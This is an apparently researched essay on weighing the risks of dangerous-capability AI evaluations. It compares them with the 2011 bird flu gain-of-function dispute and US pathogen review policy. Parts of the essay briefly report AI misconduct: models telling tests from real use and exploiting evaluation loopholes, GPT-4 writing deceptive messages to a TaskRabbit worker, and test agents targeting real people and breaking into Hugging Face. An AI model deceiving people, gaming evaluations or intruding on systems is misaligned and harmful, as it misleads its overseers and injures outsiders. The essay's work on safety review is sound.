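# Weighing risks and benefits before dangerous AI safety experiments

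## What makes a safety experiment risky, and what has to be weighed

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, usually before a model's release, to decide whether to release it and what protections it needs. But to learn the most a model can do, evaluators often have to remove its safeguards, and without them the model may cause the harm the evaluators hoped to prevent. If they leave the safeguards on, or skip the test, they may not learn how dangerous the model is until someone misuses it.

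Biologists face a similar problem in gain-of-function research, which gives an organism (in this debate, usually a pathogen) a new or stronger property so that scientists can study it. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asks whether anyone should do such research on AI systems and, if not, how anyone could test a safety method before the first time it has to work.

### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

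*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's capability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to do so. Extreme harm here means damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to break out of its local environment and keep copies of itself running elsewhere. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures only capability. A model's lack of harmful propensity offers limited reassurance, because a malicious user can still use its capabilities to cause harm.

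*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats a model's skill as dangerous only when it weakens an obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't provide the centrifuges, so it may be nearly useless to a novice but quite useful to a state that already has the laboratories.

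Evaluators cannot judge a model's abilities from its ordinary behaviour, so they use elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do by using prompts, tools or extra training, or by removing safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps, without changing the model itself, could improve its performance a good deal. A weak attempt at elicitation can therefore make a dangerous model look safe.

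*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and tool use among its methods for drawing out a model's capabilities. The company scored only 50% on this point because it had not tied its efforts to what potential attackers would attempt. That standard is sensible, and it also suggests a limit on how hard evaluators should try. A release decision depends on what a real adversary could get out of the model, so pushing the model far beyond that point adds risk and gives the company little information it needs.

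Removing safeguards is the most contentious part of elicitation. A model that declines to write attack code may be unable to write it or may only have learned to decline, and its score is the same either way. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call a model that refuses nothing "pre-mitigation". They want companies to test such models because safeguards fail in practice. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the restrictions. Customers can train the refusals away through a developer's own fine-tuning service, and thieves may steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers train a model for helpfulness and refusal together, so they never have a version without safeguards and must build a "helpful-only" model for the test.

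According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the developers' filters for its cyber tests. It also gave the AI agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) access to the open internet, since a capable human attacker would have it too.

Another reason to make tests realistic is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, similarly complains in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators have to guess how a model that knows it is being observed would behave in real use. One remedy is to make the test more realistic, most crudely by connecting it to the real world.

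### Three routes to harm

An experiment can do harm while it is running if the system acts on the outside world. For example, an agent allowed to download tools from the internet might break into a hospital's server. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation. The known examples at the time were mild. In a test of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center had used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs platform TaskRabbit. By the summer of 2026, agents in AISI's tests had targeted real people and organisations, and OpenAI had found that its own models, running with reduced refusals for an evaluation, were responsible for a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

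An experiment can also cause harm after it ends if it leaves behind something dangerous, such as model weights, a dataset, or a design for a molecule. For example, a team might train a model to design toxins and keep the weights on a shared drive, where a thief could copy them. Containment during the test does not remove this risk, which lasts as long as the dangerous material exists.

How much a model built for an experiment adds to the risk depends on what it took to make. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish ordinary fine-tuning of an existing model from work that would count as a research contribution in its own right. They liken the latter to virologists' gain-of-function experiments, above all when it produces a powerful model with broad abilities, and suggest that it may need very high security and "a demanding risk assessment". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that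 researchers who train an AI system to be harmful may uncover capabilities significantly worse than they expected. In those cases, which matter most, the risk estimate made before training will have been too low.

The last route to harm is publication. If a paper prints the sequence of prompts that got one model to plan an attack, a reader can try it on another. Elicitation techniques are sensitive for this reason, especially when they took creativity or expert knowledge to find. A result can be informative even without the method. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the nuclear bomb, where by one account the most valuable secret in the 1940s was that such a weapon could be built. They also warn that a developer that sees a rival's evaluation results may conclude that it has fallen behind and cut its own safety work to catch up.

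### What a test can be worth

The clearest benefit is better decisions about releasing models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Tests can also affect earlier decisions about training. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers should delay a planned training run, or pause one under way, if test results are worrying enough.

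Early warning is a separate and less certain benefit. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that safety cases often assume evaluators will see precursors before a dangerous capability arrives. Sometimes they will, but some capabilities appear only in larger models, so a study of a smaller one may give no warning. An early warning gives people time to build defences, and a good test shows where to build them. For instance, if a model weakens one barrier to making a pathogen, a government can tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders. A dangerous capability may also help defenders directly, since a system that can find flaws in software can help repair them.

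These benefits count only if the result could change a decision. Bowen and colleagues show how it might by combining two findings: whether the model has dangerous capabilities when its safeguards are off, and whether it reliably refuses dangerous requests when they are on.

- If it lacks the capabilities and refuses, the company can probably release it in any form, including as downloadable weights.
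- If it lacks the capabilities but complies, release may still be safe, though the company needs better safeguards before its next, stronger model.
- If it has the capabilities but refuses, the company may offer it through a restricted service and should keep the weights to itself.
- If it has the capabilities and complies, the company should not deploy it until the safeguards improve.

A risky test of an unprotected model is of little use to a company that has already decided to keep the weights private, guard them as closely as it can and apply its strongest filters, whatever the test shows. In the biological cases of 2025, for example, companies added safeguards because they could not rule out the danger. Once they had committed to those extra safeguards, a more dangerous experiment to prove that a model could help a novice would have been useful only if it might have cleared the model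 or shown that the safeguards were the wrong ones.

The decision an experiment informs may be made by someone other than the people running it. Shevlane and colleagues recommend demonstrations for policymakers, and a vivid result may persuade a government when an argument has failed. But this benefit is easy to overstate, since almost any alarming finding might influence somebody. A proposal that names the decision-maker, the choice and the result that would decide it deserves more credit than one that aims only to raise awareness.

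### Expected harm and counterfactual risk

Against the benefits stands the expected harm: the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its size, summed over the outcomes. If outcome *i* has probability *p* and size *h*, then

E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

A hypothetical test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 million of damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 billion. Its expected harm is $10,000 plus $100,000, or $110,000. Most of that comes from the $10 billion outcome, which the evaluators will probably never see and could learn almost nothing about from a hundred uneventful runs.

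The decision depends on the counterfactual risk, which is the risk an experiment adds to what would have existed without it. In the same notation, this is E with the experiment minus E without it. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of 2,400 harmful and 600 safe scientific queries, argues that it "introduces no novel risks" because it uses only harmful knowledge that was already on the public internet. This is persuasive for any single fact in the dataset, but less so for the whole collection. Somebody had to find and sort the material across 12 disciplines, and other people could train a model on a dataset like this, as Shevlane and colleagues warned. How much time the sorting would save a malicious user is an empirical question, which can't be answered by showing that the facts were already public.

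The baseline also depends on who the user is. CSIS recommends comparing what a model offers with the tools an actor already has, separately for novices, experts, organisations and states. The benefits of an experiment also need to be compared with what researchers could learn without it. If another laboratory ran an equivalent test last month and will share the results, repeating it adds little knowledge but still carries the full risk of a new experiment.

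Someone has to make these estimates in a pre-experiment review, which is a judgement, made before a study starts, on whether and under what conditions it may go ahead. Ordinary research ethics review may not cover the danger to outsiders. The SciHazard team consulted its institution's review board, which found the data collection and annotation exempt, but that clearance concerned only human participants. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI (2026) set out topics for its own review of outside testing that come much closer to covering this danger: the scope of the test, requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping.

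An approval can go out of date. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It now requires evaluators to justify such access each time. Daniel Alabi, a University of Illinois engineer interviewed in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), argues that a long-running task can also create new risk as it proceeds, so researchers should reconsider whether to continue each time a new capability or tool appears. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which researchers must halt the experiment, such as "stop if the agent contacts any address outside the test network". It leaves less of that judgement to people who are by then keen to see the result, but it works only if monitoring can detect the contact as it happens.

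### Permission, containment and publication

Disagreements about whether an experiment is "safe" are often about whether anyone may do it, how to contain it, or what to publish afterwards. Containment means the physical or technical barriers that keep an experiment from affecting the outside world. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which is about AI systems that carry out research, recommends a different safeguard for each issue: human authorisation of high-risk experiments, independent physical interlocks, and proportionate controls on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedures.

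A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Attackers can learn from a paper even if the experiment behind it was perfectly contained, and an experiment kept secret can still escape. AISI had sound reasons to test the cyber skills of new models, but the internet connection and the lack of live monitoring caused trouble. When it comes to publication, partial disclosure is often more useful than either silence or full disclosure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that a company or country may have an interest in telling others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of hazardous knowledge whose creators removed sensitive content before release, so that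 other researchers could measure the hazard without receiving that content.

The answers affect one another, so a reviewer needs all three before giving permission. Cutting the internet connection makes a cyber test safer but less realistic. Withholding the results protects against imitators but also keeps the results from the people who would build defences, and those defences may have been the main reason for running the test. If an experiment is safe only offline, and the offline version cannot answer the evaluators' question, they should not run it.

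## The bird flu experiments of 2011 and the dispute over their risk

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered bird flu viruses so that they spread between ferrets through the air. People then argued about whether to permit such experiments, how to contain the viruses and what to publish, but in almost the reverse of a sensible order. Officials first argued over what the journals should print, and scientists were still arguing in 2015 about the chance that such a virus would escape.

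### What the two teams wanted to learn

The H5N1 strain of bird flu killed roughly 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom passed between people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* (2021), health officials feared that the strain might evolve to spread more easily while staying just as deadly. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison independently looked for genetic markers of spread between mammals. Surveillance teams could then watch for those markers in viruses collected from birds and people. Both groups worked with ferrets, which virologists commonly use as a stand-in for humans when studying how flu spreads.

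Fouchier's modified H5N1 passed between ferrets through the air. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and an H1N1 strain, also spread this way and killed none of the animals, as CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals in this way.

The danger of Fouchier's virus took longer to establish. He told a conference that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark that *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014) quotes in its account of the outcry. He later stressed that no ferret had died after catching the virus through the air, although ferrets did die when his team put large doses directly into their airways.

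### A review that began at the journals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects, and US inspectors had checked the laboratories' biosafety. But the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee advising the US government, received the papers only in the autumn of 2011. The researchers had already submitted them to *Science* and *Nature* by then, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (2022), there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research at that stage because of possible misuse.

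The board voted unanimously for withholding the experimental details. Its members argued in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns and Casadevall, 2012) that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits and that the possible harm to the public was unusually large. They wanted the journals to report that H5N1 could adapt to mammals but leave out anything that would help someone rebuild the virus. The researchers disagreed but sent *Science* a revised version, as CIDRAP News reported in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011).

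This compromise required a channel for sharing the redacted details with the laboratories that needed them, but none existed. The following March, the board was still calling for one and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Without such a channel, redaction would have kept the details from surveillance teams as well as would-be attackers.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on making H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with live H5N1 viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), they extended the pause several times and ended it after a year, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close. The moratorium allowed time for debate, but the people who had the most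 to gain from the research decided when to stop and when to resume.

Meanwhile, at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised both papers, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarifications.

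NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides of the split vote. The majority thought that Fouchier's revised paper would not allow anyone to misuse the work in the near term, because the mutations it described did not appear to make a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne between ferrets. They also saw more value in the work for surveillance than they had before, and they worried that American censorship would damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on. The six dissenters concluded that the viruses did spread between ferrets and appeared to be as pathogenic as the original strain, and they expected little practical benefit soon. The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* (2012) reports that the US government sided with the majority in April and that NIH's director told the journals of the decision.

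The board therefore changed its advice partly because it had learned basic facts about a virus that already existed. One member, Michael Imperiale, said that the first version of Fouchier's paper had led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal. Any decision about publication came too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory, and Fouchier had already announced publicly that such a virus could be made. A reviewer who saw the proposals beforehand could have asked for a safer design. The dissenters considered Kawaoka's paper less dangerous because his team had used less virulent strains. The NSABB concluded that reviewers should deal with such dangers early in the research, and that experiments which change how an animal virus spreads, or which species it infects, need a detailed analysis of risks and benefits before they begin.

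### Multiplying out the risk of an accident

The NSABB had mainly weighed deliberate misuse of the published results. The attempt to put numbers on the danger dealt with accidents instead. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, published an estimate in December 2014, two months after the US government had paused new funding for experiments of this kind. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) calculates expected harm for a single outcome, a pandemic that starts with an infected laboratory worker:

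expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × number of people infected × share of them who die

They took the inputs from accident records, simulations and past pandemics:

- **Laboratory infection: 0.2% a year.** US records for 2004 to 2010 show four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, over 2,044 laboratory-years.
- **Wide spread: 5% to 60%.** A simulation by Merler and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, suggested 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave the wider range.
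- **People infected: 24% to 38% of 7 billion,** as in earlier flu pandemics.
- **Deaths among the infected: 1% to 60%.** The upper figure is close to the recorded death rate for H5N1 in people, and the lower one assumes a much weakened virus.

The first two inputs give a 0.01% to 0.12% chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year. The other two give a death toll of 17 million to 1.6 billion. The article first printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from its inputs, and an erratum later corrected the totals. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the death toll gives about 1,700 to 1.9 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. The article's own rounded range was 2,000 to 1.4 million.

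The top of this range is more than a thousand times the bottom, mostly because the death rate varies by a factor of 60. The chance of spread varies by a factor of 12. Better accident records would therefore narrow the range very little. A second source, the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per hundred full-time worker-years. At that rate, the expected toll is roughly 8,000 to 10 million deaths per worker-year.

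Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why its result might be too high or too low. Flu laboratories often take more precautions than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. On the other hand, the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was, and other countries may have weaker safety standards than the United States.

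### How Fouchier reached a figure 40 million times lower

Fouchier replied in January 2015 that his critics had applied an average accident rate to a laboratory that was much safer than average. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015), he started from the same US records and lowered the risk estimate step by step to account for the precautions in Rotterdam. His staff handled the viruses through gloves built into airtight cabinets, worked in pairs with animals, and had been vaccinated against H5N1. Anyone who might have been exposed would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine.

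He estimated that there would be less than one laboratory infection every million years, and less than one infection with onward spread every 33 billion years. The arithmetic is correct. His estimate of the chance of an infection is about 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and his estimate of the chance that an infection spreads is 20,000 times lower. The table breaks these two ratios into their parts.

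| Fouchier's adjustment | Risk falls by a factor of | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten workers, against an average of 34 per laboratory in the US records | 3.4 | People with access to a laboratory vary greatly in how long they work there |
| No recorded infection involved a virus, so fewer than one instead of four | 4 | No evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents than others |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | An arbitrary figure |
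| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | A vaccine may fail against an altered virus |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Infected staff give off less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Ferret viruses spread less well | 2 | The experiments were meant to predict spread in people |

The objections come from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). Three of the factors (10, 100 and 100) are round numbers that together account for a 100,000-fold reduction. Fouchier had conceded that no exact figure existed for the effect of individual safety measures, but he considered his guesses conservative. His critics thought that guesses about an unknown danger of this size should err toward overestimating it.

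Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently of one another, but a single mistake can defeat several of them. If a worker doesn't notice an exposure, nobody gives the drugs or orders the quarantine. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can reduce the overall risk of spread by a factor of ten at most, however well it works in the other cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review which found that investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections. They also point to three accidents in 2014 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless. The people who received it therefore had no reason to take special precautions.

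Fouchier's objection to the use of a general average was stronger. Airtight cabinets must make some difference, and nobody had recorded a laboratory infection during a decade of flu transmission studies. But the record is of little use for predicting what would follow an infection. According to Merler and colleagues, none of the 11 laboratory infections reported in the US data led to further cases. By Fouchier's own account, however, none of them involved a virus, so they are poor evidence about an airborne flu.

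A very low risk estimate is also only as reliable as the calculation behind it, a point Lipsitch and Inglesby take from the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues. Suppose that Fouchier's calculation has a 99% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, the true risk is the lowest in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year. The combined risk is then about 1 in a million, some 33,000 times Fouchier's highest figure. At the lowest pandemic toll, 17 million deaths, that is 17 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Anyone relying on the figure of 33 billion years therefore has to be almost certain that none of the assumptions behind it is badly wrong.

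A third scientist, Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, tried accepting Fouchier's chance of infection. One laboratory's risk says little about a whole field, so Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, calculated the chance of at least one infection among *n* laboratories over *y* years, where *P* is the yearly chance in each:

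E = 1 − (1 − P)ʸⁿ

With 30 laboratories, ten years and Fouchier's figure of one in a million, E is 0.0003. Klotz assumed a 10% chance that an infection would become a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did. That gives 4,200 expected deaths over the decade, or 14 a year for each laboratory, which Klotz argued no review board for research on human subjects would accept. His arithmetic is correct but leaves out Fouchier's estimates of spread. With those included, the same 30 laboratories would cause between 0.1 and 1.3 expected deaths over the decade. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether vaccination, drugs and quarantine would stop an infected worker from passing the virus on, which no one had measured.

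In his *Reply* to Klotz (Fouchier, 2015), Fouchier objected that Klotz had not justified any other way of adjusting the numbers for his laboratory's safety measures. This was fair, though Fouchier's own adjustments weren't based on measurements either. He also argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, since natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, or with a chance of roughly 3% a year. But a decision about the experiments depends on how much risk they would add to that. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 30 laboratories would add between 0.3% and 3.6% a year, at worst roughly doubling the risk, while by Fouchier's they would add practically nothing.

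Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Fouchier made his living from these experiments, as he disclosed, and Lipsitch and Inglesby were publicly arguing for a moratorium. Lipsitch and Inglesby had proposed that people without a personal stake direct the assessment. Independent assessors would still have lacked data on the most important inputs, but they would have had less reason to choose values that favored one side.

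### Benefits, and safer ways to get them

The dispute over whether the viruses would spread between people affects the benefits of the experiments as well as the risks. If viruses adapted to ferrets spread poorly between people, an escape is less dangerous, but the markers found in ferrets are also less useful for predicting a human pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a case in which only a quarter of such experiments produce a virus that is highly lethal and transmissible in people. The risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate and still be very large, but health officials who relied on the markers would prepare for the wrong virus three times out of four.

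Fouchier thought the ferret model could still reveal the fundamentals of airborne spread, as long as researchers validated their results before applying them to humans. Later evidence gives him some support. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) compiled 240 estimates of flu transmission and found that spread among ferrets explained 66% of the variation in how well flu subtypes spread among humans. Because ferrets are a useful guide, it is harder to dismiss either the experiments' benefit or their danger.

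The NSABB's majority expected the findings to help officials assess circulating strains, choose strains for vaccines and decide how much vaccine to stockpile. CDC scientists reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the mutations in H5N1 samples there. But using the mutations as warning markers doesn't show that they improve decisions. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so nobody could check whether the markers identified the right viruses. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so officials who relied on that marker might have turned their attention elsewhere. The NSABB's dissenters had a similar worry, and added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

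Another claimed benefit was conclusive proof that an H5N1 virus able to spread through the air between mammals was possible. No safer study could have provided this proof. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this but questioned whether the proof had changed any decision. Some governments were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments and continued afterwards. The virologist Peter Palese, who had doubted that H5N1 was a major threat, still regarded its spread between people as an open question.

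Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made the comparison with safer research an ethical requirement. They drew on the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of ethics for research on human subjects. They read it as allowing researchers to put human life at risk only if the humanitarian benefits are large enough to offset the risk and safer methods could not achieve them. The code was written to protect people who take part in experiments, but the reasoning seems stronger for bystanders, who never agreed to take part and in a pandemic could live anywhere.

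A reviewer therefore has to count only the benefit beyond what the same money and effort would produce elsewhere, for example in vaccine development, surveillance or safer laboratory work. The chance of unexpected discoveries doesn't favor the experiments, because the alternatives may produce them too. Virologists had already linked at least one of the mutations used in surveillance to virulence and spread before the gain-of-function experiments began. Casadevall and Shenk (2012) also suggested that researchers could develop experimental systems that would give comparable information at much lower risk.

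Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH institute that funded the two projects, believed that the benefits of gain-of-function research outweighed the risks. But he thought scientists had not yet done enough to involve the public or make their case, according to Infection Control Today's *Virus Experts Address Moratorium on Potentially Hazardous H5N1 Influenza Research* (2012). To counter the argument from alternatives, scientists would have to name a question that only the dangerous experiment can answer, and a decision that depends on the answer.

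A reviewer can apply this test without settling whether the yearly chance of a laboratory-made pandemic is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 33 billion. If a safer study would answer the same question, researchers should do that one first, whichever figure is right. The reviewer has to estimate the probability only when no safer study would answer the question.

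## How the United States reviews dangerous pathogen research

American biologists have worked under formal safety rules since the 1970s, but for decades reviewers mostly considered how to contain an experiment, and seldom whether to do it. After the ferret experiments of 2011, the US government added a review that could reject an experiment. People who write about risky AI research borrow from this system more than any other. But its reviewers judged only four projects in seven years, and in December 2026 the government was still setting up a replacement.

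### Local committees and biosafety levels

Scientists had voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on how to resume the work. They decided to use stricter containment for experiments they judged more dangerous, and not to do the most dangerous ones for the time being.

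NIH based its guidelines for such research on the same idea, and they still apply almost 50 years later, as NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) explains. An institution that takes NIH money for this work must have an institutional biosafety committee, a local panel that approves the safety arrangements before the research starts. The panel also checks that the laboratory has the right biosafety level. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for deadly agents, often ones with no vaccine or treatment, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing suits with their own air supply.

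The level also affects what a laboratory must report. A level 2 laboratory must notify NIH immediately of an overt exposure, while a laboratory at level 3 or 4 must do so even for a potential exposure (NIH, 2026). NIH's proposed rules would extend the system to unmodified natural disease agents.

A biosafety committee can judge whether a laboratory is good enough for a virus its members already understand. But the main dispute in 2011 was about whether anyone should have made the viruses at all.

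### The 2014 pause and the Gryphon assessment

In July 2014, a month after one of the CDC's accidents, researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox in the cold room of another federal laboratory. That October, the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that NIH had identified 21 affected projects.

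NIH then commissioned an ethical analysis and hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits (NSABB, 2016). Rocco Casagrande, who led the eight-month study, presented its design to the board that January. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes how the team calculated the risk of accidents, assessed the risk of deliberate misuse partly in numbers, and assessed the benefits separately. The team compared each altered virus with its natural counterpart, so the main result was how much the alteration changed the risk.

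A comparison of this kind can rank experiments by risk, but it can't show whether any of them is safe enough. Suppose an altered virus is ten times as likely as its natural parent to start a pandemic from a laboratory. If the parent's yearly chance of doing so is 1 in a billion, the altered virus's chance is still only 1 in 100 million. If the parent's chance is 1 in 10,000, the altered virus's chance is 1 in 1,000. The assessment therefore could not settle the argument between Fouchier and his critics, who disagreed about the absolute risk.

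The ratio also depends on the virus chosen for comparison. Casagrande later discussed using the 1918 pandemic strain. Almost any altered flu virus would look less alarming compared with that strain than with an ordinary seasonal one.

Gryphon had a good reason for estimating only relative risk. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents* that much of the basic data needed for an absolute estimate had never been collected, and they wanted governments to fund that research. Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon's work. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month to respond to about a thousand pages, and he commented only on the chapter on accidents.

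In May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. It recommended a special review, before funding, for any experiment that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. The board also wanted a public advisory body to help evaluate the policy, and asked the government to consider ways to oversee such work regardless of who funded it.

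### The eight P3CO criteria

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) passed most of this on to federal agencies in January 2017. The system is known as P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", a phrase from OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted its own version in December 2017 and lifted the funding pause.

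HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2017) covers pathogens that somebody has made more transmissible or virulent, and that are likely to spread uncontrollably among humans and cause serious illness or death. It leaves out natural pathogens, surveillance work and the development of vaccines. Reviewers had to recommend against a project unless it met all eight of these criteria:

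1. Independent experts have found the science sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
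6. The researchers are expected to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows officials to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion makes danger a condition of approval, which is reasonable because an experiment on a pathogen that could never cause a pandemic would do little to prepare anyone for one. The third criterion sets no numerical limit, so Fouchier and Lipsitch could both have applied it to the ferret experiments and reached opposite conclusions.

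The fourth resembles the test that Lipsitch and Galvani drew from the Nuremberg Code, but the words "the same question" weaken it, because a researcher who frames the question narrowly enough will nearly always pass. For example, there are many other ways to study how to prepare for a flu pandemic, but there may be no substitute for making a bird flu virus that spreads through the air between mammals if the question is which mutations allow it to do so.

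The funding agency first had to review a project's scientific merit and decide whether it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If so, the agency referred the proposal to a group of HHS officials with expertise in fields such as biosafety, security, law and ethics. The group could recommend approval, rejection or changes to the experiments. The funding agency then made the decision.

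### Four projects in seven years

Only four projects went through this process, all referred by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that had funded the ferret experiments. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a web page kept by the HHS office that coordinated the group, lists the outcomes. Two of the projects, both on the spread of bird flu, were first funded by NIAID in 2013 and then paused. The group found no safer way to answer the same questions and approved both with changes in 2018, and NIAID released the money in 2019. The group rejected the enhanced-pathogen part of a third project, referred in 2019, and NIAID funded only the rest. NIAID funded no part of the fourth, from 2024.

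GAO's 2023 report describes the 2019 project differently. According to GAO, the group found the proposal acceptable with extra safety measures, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. The practical result is the same in both accounts, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers rejected any proposals before 2024, because HHS doesn't publish those it declines to fund.

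The four referrals were few compared with the 200 to 300 projects a year that NIH was supporting on the 15 pathogens and toxins covered by a separate dual-use policy. That policy dealt with research whose results others could directly misuse. Most of those projects would not have produced a potential pandemic pathogen, so we cannot use this comparison to estimate how many referrals NIH missed.

### From review to prohibition

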